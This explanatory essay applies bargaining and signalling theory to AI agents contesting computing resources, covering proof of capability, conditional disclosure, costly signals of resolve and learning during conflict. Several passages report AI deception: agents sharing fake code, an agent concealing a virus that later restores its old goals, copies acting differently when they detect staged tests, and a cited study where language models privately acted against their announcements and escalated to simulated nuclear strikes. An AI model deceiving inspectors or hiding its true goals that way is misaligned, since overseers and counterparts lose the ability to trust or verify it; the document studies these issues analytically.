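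A system's performance in a test may also differ from its performance in practice. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a system that answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on other questions from the same set, but real tasks do not come from such sets. A system may do much better in practice, where it can try approaches that the testers did not think of. It may also do worse. One reason, according to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, is that benchmark tasks resemble those that suit current training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success.

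B can demonstrate its capability by proving a theorem in a formal language, so that a program can check every step. A can run the checker itself, so it does not have to trust B or even understand the argument. If A chose the theorem and nobody had proved it before, B cannot have copied the answer. This is about as strong as evidence of capability gets, but A learns little from it about how B would do in a contest over computing time. Proving a theorem needs no access to A's systems, nobody is trying to stop B while it works, and A cannot tell from the finished proof how many machines B used or whether B could spare them in a fight.

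B's ability also doesn't determine what B will choose to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this distinction when discussing safety testing: a system's success at a task is weak evidence of when it will attempt the task, how reliably it will succeed, or whether its circumstances will allow the harm that people fear. A may be quite sure that B could damage A's systems and still not know whether B thinks the prize is worth the effort.

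### Disclosure with conditions attached

A strong agent may withhold evidence of its strength because the evidence would also help its opponent. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) illustrates this with two countries, A and B, on the verge of war. B is either strong or weak, and it has a weak point in one of two places. A could make a sneak attack on either place, but it would lose more by choosing the wrong one than it would gain by choosing the right one, so it does not attack without knowing where the weak point is. If B lets A's inspectors assess its army, they will also find the weak point.

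Suppose a strong B wins a war with probability 0.6 and a weak B with probability 0.2, the two types are equally likely, and war lowers each side's payoff by 0.05. An attack on the weak point would lower B's payoff by 0.1. A can offer B 0.55, which both types accept, and keep 0.45. Or it can offer 0.15, which only the weak type accepts, and get 0.6 on average. A therefore makes the lower offer, and a strong B fights and gets 0.55 on average. If the strong B had admitted the inspectors, A would have offered 0.55 and then attacked the weak point, leaving B with 0.45. A strong B therefore refuses the inspectors and fights.

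*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, adds that without the weak point a strong B would prove its strength and unravelling would occur. In the model, this depends on how B breaks a tie between disclosing and not disclosing, because a strong B that proves its strength gets an offer equal to its value from fighting, as in the ultimatum case above, and so gains nothing by disclosing.

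In their solution, B's program reveals everything if A's program commits to giving B a share equal to its true chance of winning and to leaving the weak point alone. Otherwise B's program reveals nothing and fights. A strong B then gets 0.6 and a weak one 0.2, each 0.05 more than it would get by fighting. A gets 0.6 on average, compared with 0.55 if it refuses and B fights. Neither side gains by backing out, so there is no war.

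Without proof of B's strength, no voluntary procedure could have guaranteed peace here, because the total cost of war, 0.1, is below Fey and Ramsay's threshold of 0.2. Under conditional disclosure, a weak B would still like 0.6, but it cannot show the strength needed to get it.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version of this result. Some set of programs produces a given outcome in equilibrium if the agents could reach that outcome by acting together and it gives every type at least as much as that type could secure if the others set out to punish it. These outcomes include peaceful ones that waste nothing, but also worse ones, and the agents still have to settle on the same outcome.

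The programs also have to avoid a deadlock in which each waits for the other to disclose. In the basic version, each program checks whether the other is the exact program it expects. That works but rules out cooperation with a program that behaves the same way and has different code. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore adapt an idea from the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld. Their program usually simulates the other to see whether it would disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability it discloses and cooperates unconditionally, so the chain of simulations ends. A cheat can exploit this, but if the probability is 1 percent, cheating gains at most about 2 percent of the largest payoff in the game.

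The result needs strong assumptions. Agents must be unable to fake disclosure, and their commitments must bind. B's program must fight if A refuses the arrangement, even if A then makes an offer that B would rather accept. Each agent must know its own type, so an agent that has never measured its strength has nothing to disclose. The program version also needs a shared source of randomness, so that the simulations stop together. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) identifies two further restrictions: the programs directly observe each other's randomisation probabilities, and they can follow only a limited range of policies. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that their model requires.

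### Showing the strength without the secret behind it

Conditional disclosure would be unnecessary in the war example if B could prove its strength without revealing its weak point. DiGiovanni and Clifton compare B to a firm, described in earlier economic work, that stays silent because disclosure would reveal a secret technology. AI agents could face the same problem if their abilities and vulnerabilities are mixed together in one neural network, because handing over the network's parameters to prove the abilities would also expose the vulnerabilities.

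A demonstration can sometimes show A what B can do without revealing how B does it. This works better with a mathematical proof than with a cyberattack, which may show A the flaw it needs to repair.

Partial disclosure does not always bring peace. In another of DiGiovanni and Clifton's examples, a village's warriors hide on a mountain, and they are tougher the higher they camp. The enemy will drop paratroopers as close to them as it can, while the villagers want the paratroopers to land as far from the village as possible. Warriors high on the mountain gain by revealing their position. Those lower down prefer to keep it secret, because an enemy that has to guess will land further up. In the equilibrium they describe, about 62 percent of the possible positions are low enough to keep secret, and all of these lead to a fight, even though the village can reveal as much or as little as it likes.

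### Is it the real system?

All of this assumes that the code A sees is the code B runs. An agent could share code that looks strong and honest, then run something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must show that the code it has shared governs its behaviour. Sharing code creates another problem, because the other side may be able to read private information from it before disclosing anything in return.

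One proposal is for the agents to place copies of themselves in a secure box. The copies read each other's code in full but report only what the agents have agreed to disclose. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents. This protects secrets without a mediator, but each agent still needs some way to know that the box works as promised and that the other's copy is genuine, which closer inspection of the copy would not show.

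The task is harder when agents are developed separately. A neural network's commitments may be implicit in its parameters, and DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that independently trained agents could understand each other's commitments unless their developers planned for it. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) similarly objects that requiring agents to reveal their source code or commitment strategies may be impractical and lead to incompatible systems.

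A live test avoids part of the problem. If A sets a new task and B completes it immediately, A does not need to know which code B ran, because B has access to something with the ability. B may have had help from a stronger system, but A would be wrong to fear B's strength only if B would lack that help in a contest. Inspection could reveal B's limits and commitments as well as its abilities, but it is less useful if B can substitute a fake.

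## Why is willingness to fight harder to prove?

B can prove that it can break into a test system by breaking into one. It has no similar way to prove that it would fight if A offered it 0.30 of the computing block, because that claim is about what B would do in a situation that has not arisen and in which it would suffer losses. A contest would settle the question, but proving resolve is meant to avoid a contest.

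A weak agent cannot complete a task beyond its ability, however much it would gain, so completing the task proves capability. Resolve is harder to prove because an irresolute agent can make any threat and pay any fee that a resolute one can, and holds back only when it would not benefit from the act. Evidence of resolve therefore has to come from costly signals, which are acts that convince because an agent of another type would not benefit from copying them.

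Talk alone usually can't prove resolve, because an irresolute agent can announce that it will fight as easily as a resolute one. In the earlier example, A expects 0.55 from a contest, while B expects 0.38 if it is resolute and 0.20 if it is not, and is equally likely to be either. A offers 0.20 whatever B announces. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, credit Fearon with the general result that cheap talk in a setting like this one doesn't change the offer or the chance of war in any equilibrium.

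### When the size of a demand is informative

Talk fails to prove resolve partly because of how the agents bargain. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) identifies two conditions under which a larger demand can reveal greater resolve even though making it carries no penalty in itself. First, both sides must share the gains from avoiding a fight, so that a compromise is worth having. Second, a large demand must sometimes fail even when the other side believes the threat behind it. Under these conditions, an agent that demands more gives up a good chance of winning a smaller concession.

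Suppose B can get all, half or none of the block, and has one of two jobs to run. One job splits easily, so half the block would give B 0.6 of the full value. The other barely runs on half the machines, so half would give B only 0.1. B expects 0.2 from a contest with either job. It doesn't know how much A cares about the block, but thinks A would grant half if asked for half with probability 0.9, and the whole if asked for the whole with probability 0.3. If A refused either request, it would concede nothing.

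If B's job splits easily, B expects 0.56 from asking for half and 0.44 from asking for everything, so it asks for half. If the job does not split, half the block is worth less to B than fighting, so it asks for everything. When B demands the whole block, A can therefore conclude that B would fight if it got only half. But if B thinks A would concede the whole block more than 45 percent of the time, B asks for everything whichever job it has, and A learns nothing from the demand.

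Trager's historical example is the first Gulf War. In February 1991 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait City in four days and the whole of Kuwait in 21. The United States insisted on two days for the city and seven for the whole country, which would have forced the Iraqi army to leave equipment behind. The United States could probably have had the slower withdrawal without more fighting, so refusing it showed Iraq how much the faster one mattered. The ground war went ahead anyway. Trager claims that such demands change what the other side believes, which does not always lead to a settlement.

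Neither condition holds in the running example. A's offer gives B no more than B would get by fighting, and A would be certain to offer 0.38 if it believed that B was resolute. An irresolute B therefore loses nothing by exaggerating its resolve.

Threats can also convey information because they affect later relations. In Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, a threat changes how others see a state's intentions. This is dangerous, so only a sufficiently resolved state takes the risk. The same danger can lead a resolved state to keep quiet, which may result in a war that a threat would have prevented. An AI agent that deals with the same opponents every day would have similar reasons for caution.

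### Paying to be believed

When words are not enough to show that it will fight, an agent can back them by accepting a loss. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for a state to do this. It can sink costs, paying for something whether or not anyone challenges it, as when it mobilises troops. Or it can tie its hands, arranging to suffer later if it backs down, as when a leader makes a public threat and voters would punish a retreat. Tying its hands makes giving way worse for the state but does it no harm if no challenge comes, whereas a pure sunk cost doesn't affect the choice between fighting and giving way.

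In the equilibria of Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either signal, because a leader who has paid for a signal or staked a reputation on it always responds to a challenge. Leaders also do better on average by tying their hands than by paying for a signal, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war. Fearon noted that real leaders sometimes bluff, and left open why the models' reasoning against bluffing does not always hold in practice.

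Whether spending can reveal B's type depends on how the types differ. Suppose they differ only in how much they would lose by fighting, as in the running example. A offers 0.45, the most it would concede, if B first wastes 0.05, and 0.20 if B wastes nothing. Either type ends up with 0.40 by wasting the 0.05, which is 0.02 more than the resolute B expects from fighting and 0.20 more than the irresolute B would otherwise get. Both would therefore do it, and A would not learn which type it faces. Requiring more waste makes matters worse, because above 0.07 the resolute B would rather fight, while the irresolute B would waste up to 0.25. Any given share of the block is worth the same to both types, so they gain equally from a better settlement and differ only in that the resolute B has a better alternative to settling.

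Spending can show willingness to fight if the types differ in how much they value the prize. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a contest would do $1 million of damage to B, however much B values the block. A makes the same two offers as before.

| | Resolute B | Irresolute B |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the whole block | $20 million | $5 million |
| Value of 0.45 of the block | $9 million | $2.25 million |
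| Best it can do without paying | $7 million, by fighting | $1 million, by accepting 0.20 |
| Most it would pay for the better offer | $2 million | $1.25 million |

If A requires B to waste 1.5 million dollars, only a resolute B will do it. Fearon studied how states communicate their interests, meaning how much an issue matters to them, which is the case where sinking costs makes sense.

The example depends on two further assumptions. First, B must get a good part of the gain from settling. If A offered the resolute B only the 0.35 that it would get by fighting, B would have no reason to waste anything. Second, a dollar must matter equally to both types. An AI agent whose goals give little weight to money or machines could waste them freely, so A would learn little from watching it do so.

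Few real signals are purely sunk costs. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilisation costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war, which makes a state more willing to fight one. Once a model includes both effects, bluffing becomes possible again. Between AI agents, if B hires extra machines for the dispute, A's prospects in a contest get worse, so A has a reason to concede more even if it has learned nothing about B's resolve.

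In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) adds two more kinds of signal by asking when the agent loses something by signaling and whether that loss depends on what the agent does later.

| Signal | When B pays | What the cost depends on | Possible example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk cost | Now | Nothing B does later | B deletes some of its own stored work |
| Instalment cost | Later | Nothing B does later | B signs an agreement to pay a monthly fee that it cannot cancel |
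| Tied hands | Later | B pays only if it backs down | B promises its users compensation if it gives way |
| Reducible cost | Now | B recovers the cost if it carries out its threat | B pays a deposit that it gets back only by fighting |

Quek tested all four signals in controlled experiments. Each made a threat more credible when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when the cost was low. The experiments measured how convincing people found the signals, not whether the signals reliably distinguish resolute actors from irresolute ones. A deposit that B recovers by fighting also gives B more reason to fight, so it creates some of the resolve it appears to reveal.

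### Tying hands over a divisible prize

Public commitments have the same double effect. Tarar and Leventoğlu study them in the bargaining model used here, with two types that differ only in their cost of war. They argue that earlier work overrated commitments as signals because it mostly assumed an indivisible prize.

In their model, an agent that publicly commits to a share but settles for less incurs a penalty proportional to the shortfall. It incurs no penalty if it fights. Suppose the penalty is three times the shortfall. A resolute B that commits to 0.46 will then accept no less than 0.44, because the penalty of 0.06 would leave it with 0.38, its value from fighting. A is willing to concede up to 0.45, so it would offer 0.44 if it found the commitment convincing.

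But an irresolute B could make the same commitment. It would also get 0.44, and would keep 0.38 after the penalty instead of the 0.20 it could otherwise expect. The resolute B can prevent this only by committing to more than about 0.47. It then needs more than 0.45 to settle, and A would rather fight than give up that much. An irresolute B gains nothing by copying a commitment that leads to a fight, so A can tell which B it faces, but A and the resolute B still fight.

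A smaller commitment can prevent a contest without revealing anything about B. If both types commit to 0.36, nothing changes for the resolute B, which would refuse less than 0.38 anyway, but the irresolute B now needs 0.32 instead of 0.20. A low offer would then bring A 0.615 on average, less than the 0.62 it gets by offering 0.38, which both types accept. A therefore offers 0.38, and there is no contest.

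Tarar and Leventoğlu conclude that public commitments can coerce opponents and generate resolve, but are not a useful way to reveal resolve that already exists. AI agents disputing computing time would be in the situation they describe, because computing time can be finely divided. An agent with a single indivisible aim, such as being the only holder of a particular password, would be closer to the older models, in which a commitment can reveal resolve and allow a settlement.

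### Risking a contest

Spending fails to separate types that differ in their cost of fighting because it costs them both the same. A risk of fighting does not. Suppose A has offered 0.30, and B can accept it or demand 0.38 and run some risk that A will fight instead of agreeing. If the demand leads to a contest with probability r, the irresolute B expects

0.38(1 − r) + 0.20r = 0.38 − 0.18r.

This is more than 0.30 as long as r is below 4/9, about 44 percent. At or above that risk, the irresolute B has no reason to copy the demand. The resolute B expects 0.38 whatever the risk, because fighting is also worth 0.38 to it, so it would refuse 0.30.

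The calculation concerns only B's incentives, so it doesn't show that A would choose to fight that often or would have offered 0.30 to begin with. It does show why risk can separate types that a wasted payment cannot, and it fits Fey and Ramsay's finding that a side benefits from greater resolve only if there is some chance of a contest. But if the risk is 4/9, even a resolute B that is telling the truth ends up in a contest almost half the time. Fearon made the general point in 1995 that rational leaders with incentives to misrepresent their resolve may be unable to clarify it without creating a real risk of war.

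The risk can also come from chance rather than from A's decision. Tarar and Leventoğlu's list of known signals includes what the strategist Thomas Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". As an AI agent, B could make such a threat precise by publishing a program that draws a random number and attacks with a stated probability unless A accepts. A would still need some assurance that B will run the program and not stop it if the draw triggers an attack.

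### Could an agent's goals be open to inspection?

All these signals are substitutes for observing directly what an agent wants. States have to use them because no one can read a leader's mind, but AI agents may have other options. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) discusses how an AGI might prove what its utility function is, meaning the rule by which it values outcomes. It could show its code to others or rewrite that code to make its goals easier to read. Several AGIs could also submit their code to a program that reports only their utility functions.

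If B's goals contained an explicit value for the block and for each machine it might lose, A could work out cB from those values without asking B to waste resources or risk a contest. Hard evidence could then establish B's resolve, much as it can establish capability. In the running example, A would offer 0.38 to a resolute B and 0.20 to an irresolute one, and would keep 0.71 on average instead of 0.675.

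As with proof of strength, B gains nothing from making its goals readable unless A shares the benefit, but B may still find it hard to refuse. Miller and colleagues imagine a spell that would force a person to tell the truth and that everyone could recognise. Anyone who declined to cast it before a trial or a business deal would look dishonest. An agent that could easily make its goals readable but chose not to would arouse the same suspicion, just as silence about strength can reveal that an agent is weak.

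An agent's past conduct is also evidence of its willingness to fight, and AI agents may produce far more of this evidence than people do. Miller and colleagues note that an agent's actions can reveal its utility function, and that to mislead observers it would have to act against its own interests. If a hundred copies of B have each received low offers and ninety have fought, an agent facing another copy has better evidence of whether it will fight than a government has about a new foreign leader. A's developers might also be able to run a copy of B through staged disputes and count how often it gives way.

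When copies of an AI agent share a record, each has a reason to protect it. If one copy gives way over a small prize, opponents may make low offers to all the others, so it may fight for a share that is not worth fighting for on its own. This still counts as resolve, since the copy really will accept the losses from fighting. But the copies would be less willing to fight if they expected no further disputes, and an observer who had taken their willingness as a sign of how much they valued the prize would then overestimate their resolve.

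Copies may also differ in what they have at stake. Two copies of one model can have different instructions, owners and unfinished jobs, so the same hour of computing time may be essential to one and nearly useless to the other. A shared record is better evidence of how a model weighs losses than of how much a prize is worth to a particular copy.

### Why the proof may not last

Proof of an agent's goals is useful only if those goals stay the same until they matter. A person's values usually change slowly, but a developer can retrain a model between one dispute and the next, and an advanced agent might change its own goals. Miller and colleagues argue that such an agent would have a reason to do so if the change serves its existing goals, it cares how others treat it, and others can at least partly observe its utility function.

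In one example, two agents must agree on how to split 100 dollars or get nothing. If one agent changes its goals so that it would hate to receive less than 80 dollars, and the other can see this, the other will probably concede 80. If both have made the change, they get nothing. An agent might also give itself a desire for revenge or a strong aversion to yielding to blackmail. These changes create real resolve, which the agent wants others to see. In the bargaining model, they work like tied hands by raising the minimum the agent will accept, and they can eliminate the bargaining range if both agents use them.

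An agent would do even better by only appearing to change its goals, which makes a real change hard for an observer to verify. Miller and colleagues describe an agent that changes its utility function but hides a virus that will later restore the old one. The new version would not want to change back, so the virus has to act against its will, and the agent may have to search its own code for traps that an earlier version left there. An opponent that inspected the agent before the virus acted would read its current goals correctly but mispredict its later behavior.

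Self-modification also makes an agent's reputation a less reliable guide to its behaviour. People often keep their word because breaking it would harm their later dealings. An agent that broke a promise could publicly rewrite its goals so that others trusted it again. Miller and colleagues argue that an agent that can do this has less to lose by cheating, so others have less reason to rely on its past behaviour. This weakens the case for using the shared record of many copies, particularly if all of them can be updated overnight.

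An agent may behave differently when more is at stake, even if its goals never change. A can't infer from ninety fights over single hours of computing time what B would do if a contest could destroy B's whole data centre. Staged disputes with a copy of B have the same weakness if the copy can tell that nothing real depends on the outcome.

An agent built from a neural network may also not contain a number for how much of the block it would fight for. A might be able to find out only by running the network through a detailed simulation of the dispute, including all the losses and reports that would affect its choices. In the running example, knowing B's type for certain is worth 0.035 of the block to A. If an adequate simulation used resources worth more than that, A would do better to make its usual offer and accept the risk of a contest.

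An AI agent's resolve should therefore be easiest to prove when its goals are explicit, a single inspection covers everything that affects its decision, and neither the agent nor its developer can change those goals before the dispute ends. A simple bargaining program on hardware that no one can alter could meet these conditions. Opponents of a regularly updated language model, which does not meet them, would have to judge its resolve mainly by its behaviour.

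### What language models inferred about each other

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how well language models judge each other from behaviour. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises totalling 329 turns. Each pair of models played each other six times, and each model played itself once.

On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them on a scale from −95 to 1,000 that the models could not see, and counted an action as matching an announcement if their scores were within 50 points of each other. The models also rated each other's credibility. The rating that Payne calls resolve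 measures whether a player follows through on what it has said it wants, which is different from willingness to fight.

| Model | Actions that matched announcements | Ratings of its resolve as "highly credible" | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72% | 46% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 75% | 51% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 26% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

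(The wins exclude games in which a model played itself.)

GPT-5.2 had the best ratings for resolve but lost every game that had no deadline. A reputation for keeping one's word helps in a dispute only when one makes threats. GPT-5.2 usually announced restraint and then showed it, so its opponents believed it and pushed further.

When the scenario set a deadline, GPT-5.2's average action rose from 78 to 200 on Payne's scale, roughly the difference between a conventional assault and moving nuclear weapons forward. Its resolve was rated highly credible 67 percent of the time, up from 43 percent.

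Some opponents adjusted too late. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory with two turns left. GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude inferred that "their resolve may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini expected an all-out conventional attack from GPT-5.2, which had often done less than it announced. GPT-5.2 instead ordered a series of tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident built into the simulation turned the order into all-out nuclear war.

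GPT-5.2's restraint depended on what it would lose by giving way, but these opponents had treated that restraint as a fixed trait. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 could lose ground on one turn and still have a chance to regain it later. On the last turns of a game with a deadline, giving way meant certain defeat. To infer resolve from past concessions, an observer needs to consider what the agent stood to lose by making each one.

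At low levels of escalation, 84 percent of Claude's actions matched its announcements. But 70 percent of its actions at middle levels and 60 percent at high levels went further than it had announced. An opponent that judged Claude by its behaviour in minor clashes would have expected its announcements to remain accurate when more was at stake. GPT-5.2 noticed that Claude often exceeded its stated intentions, but at one point attributed this to poor judgement. Payne sees it as a deliberate strategy.

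The models were better at predicting ordinary moves. Claude's predictions fell within 50 points of the opponent's action 66 percent of the time, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.2 and 51 percent for Gemini. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate its opponents' aggression, while Gemini tended to overestimate it.

Threats had little visible effect. Payne counted 285 explicit conditional threats, and the opponent de-escalated on the next turn after only 27 percent of them. The success rate was nearly the same for GPT-5.2, which made 241 of the threats, and Claude, which made 34. This is consistent with threats being cheap talk, but it's weak evidence because Payne did not compare these turns with similar turns without threats.

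The design limits what the results can show about signalling, because both sides moved at once and saw each other's announcements only on the following turn. An announcement therefore could not affect the opponent's response to the action it described. When GPT-5.2 ordered the tactical strikes against Gemini, it announced them accurately, but Gemini could not read the warning until the next turn.

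The swing in GPT-5.2's results is based on 12 games, four without a deadline and eight with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so their effects are hard to separate. Some of those scenarios also raised the stakes. In one, defeat would mean the destruction of the players' political system, and in another, the side that hesitated faced annihilation. The models were also playing characters, with instructions that described one leader as cautious and the other as unpredictable and fond of risk, and gave each side an assessment of the other's temperament. The models may act differently when they control real resources and act for themselves.

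Unlike agents in the standard model, the players also did not bargain over a division. Eight of the thirty options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender, but no model chose any of them in any game. The experiment therefore does not measure how much each would have conceded to avoid a fight.

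## What does fighting itself reveal?

Agents that fail to agree and start fighting can keep making offers between battles and stop when they find terms both accept, which is how most wars between states end. The outcome of each battle is evidence of strength, because an agent cannot win battles by pretending to be strong. Ramsay (2008), in *Settling It on the Field*, adds that a country's willingness to keep fighting is evidence of how much it wants what it is fighting for.

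If A knows p and is unsure only of B's costs, it learns nothing new about B from a battle and has to learn from the offers B refuses. If A is unsure of B's strength, it can learn from both battles and refusals.

Powell (2004), in *Bargaining and Learning While Fighting*, compared secret costs and secret strength in a single model. War is a series of battles in which the states risk military collapse. The side that lacks information makes the offers, and can make several between battles. Fearon and Jin (2021), in *Armed Conflict Bargaining*, summarise and extend Powell's results. When only costs are secret, battles disappear as the number of offers before the first battle grows, but when strength is secret, at least one battle may be unavoidable, however many offers come first.

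### Why secret costs lead to short fights

In the running example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, and B will accept 0.38 if it is resolute or 0.20 if it is not. When A could make only one offer, it offered 0.20 and accepted a 50 percent chance of a contest. Now suppose each refusal leads to a battle, after which A can make a new offer, and each battle has a 10 percent chance of ending the contest. An irresolute B that expects A to offer 0.38 next time won't accept 0.20 now. Refusing gives it a 90 percent chance of 0.38 and a 10 percent chance of a final outcome worth about 0.20 after costs, so it won't accept less than 0.362.

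If offers come faster, so that the contest has only a 1 percent chance of ending between one offer and the next, B holds out for 0.378. A saves almost nothing by starting low, so it offers close to 0.38 from the beginning. Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase's analysis of a seller who cannot charge a high price because buyers expect a lower one soon. A has this problem because it cannot commit to keeping its offer the same after B refuses it.

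Fearon and Jin give a numerical example in which a government makes offers to rebels whose costs it doesn't know, and each side is equally likely to win a fight to the finish. The fighting lasts at most three months if the government makes one offer a month, and at most three days if it makes one a day. The chance that fighting starts barely changes (58 percent with monthly offers and 56 percent with daily ones), because the government still tries a slightly lower offer first.

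### Why secret strength can lead to long ones

In the earlier example of secret strength, p is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.78. A strong B needs at least 0.38 to accept a deal, and a weak B needs at least 0.20. A would get 0.73 by fighting a weak B, so it would never concede more than 0.27 to a B it knew was weak. If A made an offer between 0.27 and 0.38 that only a weak B would accept, it would regret the deal as soon as B agreed, because that would reveal that B was weak.

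A won't simply offer 0.38 either, because fighting is worth slightly more to it. To get a weak B to accept less, A has to make the wait for 0.38 long and dangerous. A weak B will accept 0.27 only if its chance of lasting until the better offer is about 39 percent, since 0.20 + 0.39 × 0.18 is 0.27. If a fight to the finish takes ten days on average and the agents are very patient, the wait must be about nine and a half days.

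Fearon and Jin show that, if strong and weak types are equally likely to last through a battle, the offers take just as long to climb to 0.27 as they then take to reach 0.38. When offers are very frequent, the longest possible contest is therefore

2 × 10 days × ln(0.18 / 0.07) ≈ 19 days.

The 0.18 is the gap between what the two types of B will accept, and the 0.07 is the total loss caused by fighting. If that loss were only 0.02, the limit would rise to 44 days. Smaller losses make peace harder to guarantee and can also let contests last longer.

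Most of the learning happens at the start. By Fearon and Jin's formulas, the chance in this example that B is weak and accepts one of A's first offers is 18 percent. If B refuses them, A's estimate of the chance that B is weak drops from 50 to 39 percent. It then hardly changes for almost 19 days, while A's offers rise slowly and B almost always refuses. About 85 percent of the contests that the first offers don't settle end in victory for one side before A offers 0.38.

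The table gives some of Fearon and Jin's examples. The two types of rebels differ in their costs in every row, and also in strength in the last three.

| Rebels' chance of winning a fight to the finish | Offers | Chance of a war | Longest possible war | Wars that end in outright victory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for both types | Monthly | 58% | 3 months | 16% |
| 50% for both types | Daily | 56% | 3 days | 1% |
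| 51% if strong, 49% if weak | Monthly | 78% | 9 months | 35% |
| 51% if strong, 49% if weak | Daily | 81% | 6.6 months | 27% |
| 75% if strong, 25% if weak | Monthly | 26% | 62 months | 97% |

With daily offers, a difference of two percentage points in strength raises the limit from three days to more than six months. When strong and weak rebels differ greatly, war is less likely to start, because weak rebels nearly always accept the first offer. Those who refuse are almost all strong, but the government still takes years to offer them enough.

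Battles shorten the process when surviving them is a sign of strength. Weak rebels then gain less by imitating strong ones, since they may not survive long enough to collect the better offer. In another example, weak rebels would hold out for a year on average, and the government can never defeat strong ones. War starts 77 percent of the time, but it lasts at most 35 months, and 73 percent of wars end in a deal.

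### When accepting an offer is dangerous

These results assume that A keeps any deal that B accepts. If A can go back to fighting, a weak B that accepts 0.25 reveals its weakness, and A can then push it down to 0.20. A weak B therefore refuses everything below 0.38, just as a strong one does, so A learns nothing from a refusal.

A can then learn about B's strength only from the battles. Suppose a fight to the finish would take ten days on average against a weak B and twenty against a strong one. Each day that B holds out, A becomes slightly more confident that B is strong. If A starts with even odds, Fearon and Jin's formula gives about 23 days of fighting before A makes an offer that B might accept, compared with a limit of about nine and a half days if deals were binding. If A starts out 90 percent sure that B is weak, the formula gives 67 days. A may keep making offers in the meantime,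 but both sides know that B will reject them.

Fearon and Jin call this "fighting rather than bargaining" and argue that it resembles real wars, in which the sides often stick to incompatible demands for long periods and then suddenly start negotiating seriously. They cite Dan Reiter's study of 22 decisions in six major wars, which found that leaders often kept or even raised their demands after serious defeats. If leaders were simply correcting mistaken estimates of strength, they should have adjusted their demands as the battles went by. Fearon and Jin don't claim to have fitted their model to data, and these wars may have had several causes.

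The right remedy for a conflict depends on its cause. Better military analysis from a third party can help two sides that have misjudged their chances, but weak agents that are afraid to reveal their weakness need a third party that will enforce the deal.

### Do offers reveal more than battles?

In the models so far, only the side without private information makes offers. In *The Principle of Convergence in Wartime Negotiations* (Slantchev 2003), the two sides take turns making offers, and they fight a battle after every refusal. A is unsure of its chance of winning each battle because B may be weak, moderately strong or very strong.

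If both sides are patient enough, A first makes an offer that only a weak B accepts. After a battle, a moderately strong B proposes terms that A will accept, while a very strong B makes a demand that it knows A will refuse. After a second battle, A knows that it faces a very strong B and offers enough to settle. The two sides therefore settle after at most two battles, unless a battle ends the war first.

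Suppose A's chance of winning a battle is 0.7 against a weak B, 0.5 against a moderately strong one and 0.3 against a very strong one, and the three types are equally likely. Five straight defeats would still leave a 1 percent chance that B is weak, whereas if B refuses the first offer, A can rule that out. The next battle helps A tell the two remaining types apart: the chance that B is very strong rises from 50 to 58 percent if A loses and falls to 38 percent if A wins.

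Slantchev concludes that offers and refusals reveal more than battles, which are a noisy source of information. Fearon and Jin find almost the reverse when deals do not bind, with all the information coming from battles. The main reason for the difference seems to be that Slantchev assumes a settlement will hold, so a weak B can safely reveal its weakness by accepting an offer. Slantchev also acknowledges that offers are so informative partly because the model requires the sides to keep making them.

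In Slantchev's model, battles also change the military position. The terms of a settlement depend on that position, so both sides want to win the last battle before they sign.

### When refusals fail to separate types

A refusal is informative only if some other type of B would have accepted. In *Slow to Learn* (Spaniel and Bils 2018), A knows B's strength and how much B would lose by fighting, but not how far B wants to conquer A. If A can make only one offer, this uncertainty works exactly like uncertainty about who would win. But when the sides bargain while they fight, delay hurts every type of B equally, so A can never fully tell the types apart. Wars last longer, and nobody benefits. Spaniel and Bils suggest that this helps explain why wars over territory differ from other wars, and why civil wars differ from wars between states.

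Uncertainty about resolve can also produce long contests if one side might be unwilling to settle on any terms. In *Reasons for Peace*, Ramos-Mercado assumes that each side knows the other's strength and how much the other loses by fighting, but that there is a small chance that either is obstinate, meaning that it demands everything and never gives way. An ordinary combatant gains by acting as if it were obstinate. The weaker side may concede at the outset. If it does not, the two fight a war of attrition in which each waits for the other to give in. A side that keeps taking heavy losses without softening its demands gradually convinces its opponent that it is obstinate.

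This seems to contradict the finding that secret costs lead to short fights, but the two models differ in what B will accept. In Fearon and Jin's, A can always secure peace by offering 0.38, because even the most resolute B would accept that. An obstinate B accepts nothing short of the whole prize, and A may be imitating obstinacy too. Ramos-Mercado proposes the obstinacy model as an explanation for wars between very unequal sides, which are hard to explain by uncertainty about who is stronger. By one of Ramos-Mercado's estimates, one side had ten times the other's military capacity in a quarter of wars.

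### Does fighting make beliefs converge?

Many scholars have argued that fighting ends wars by bringing the two sides' expectations together. In Slantchev's version, the principle of convergence, a war stops being useful once the sides agree on how likely each outcome is, even if neither believes it will lose.

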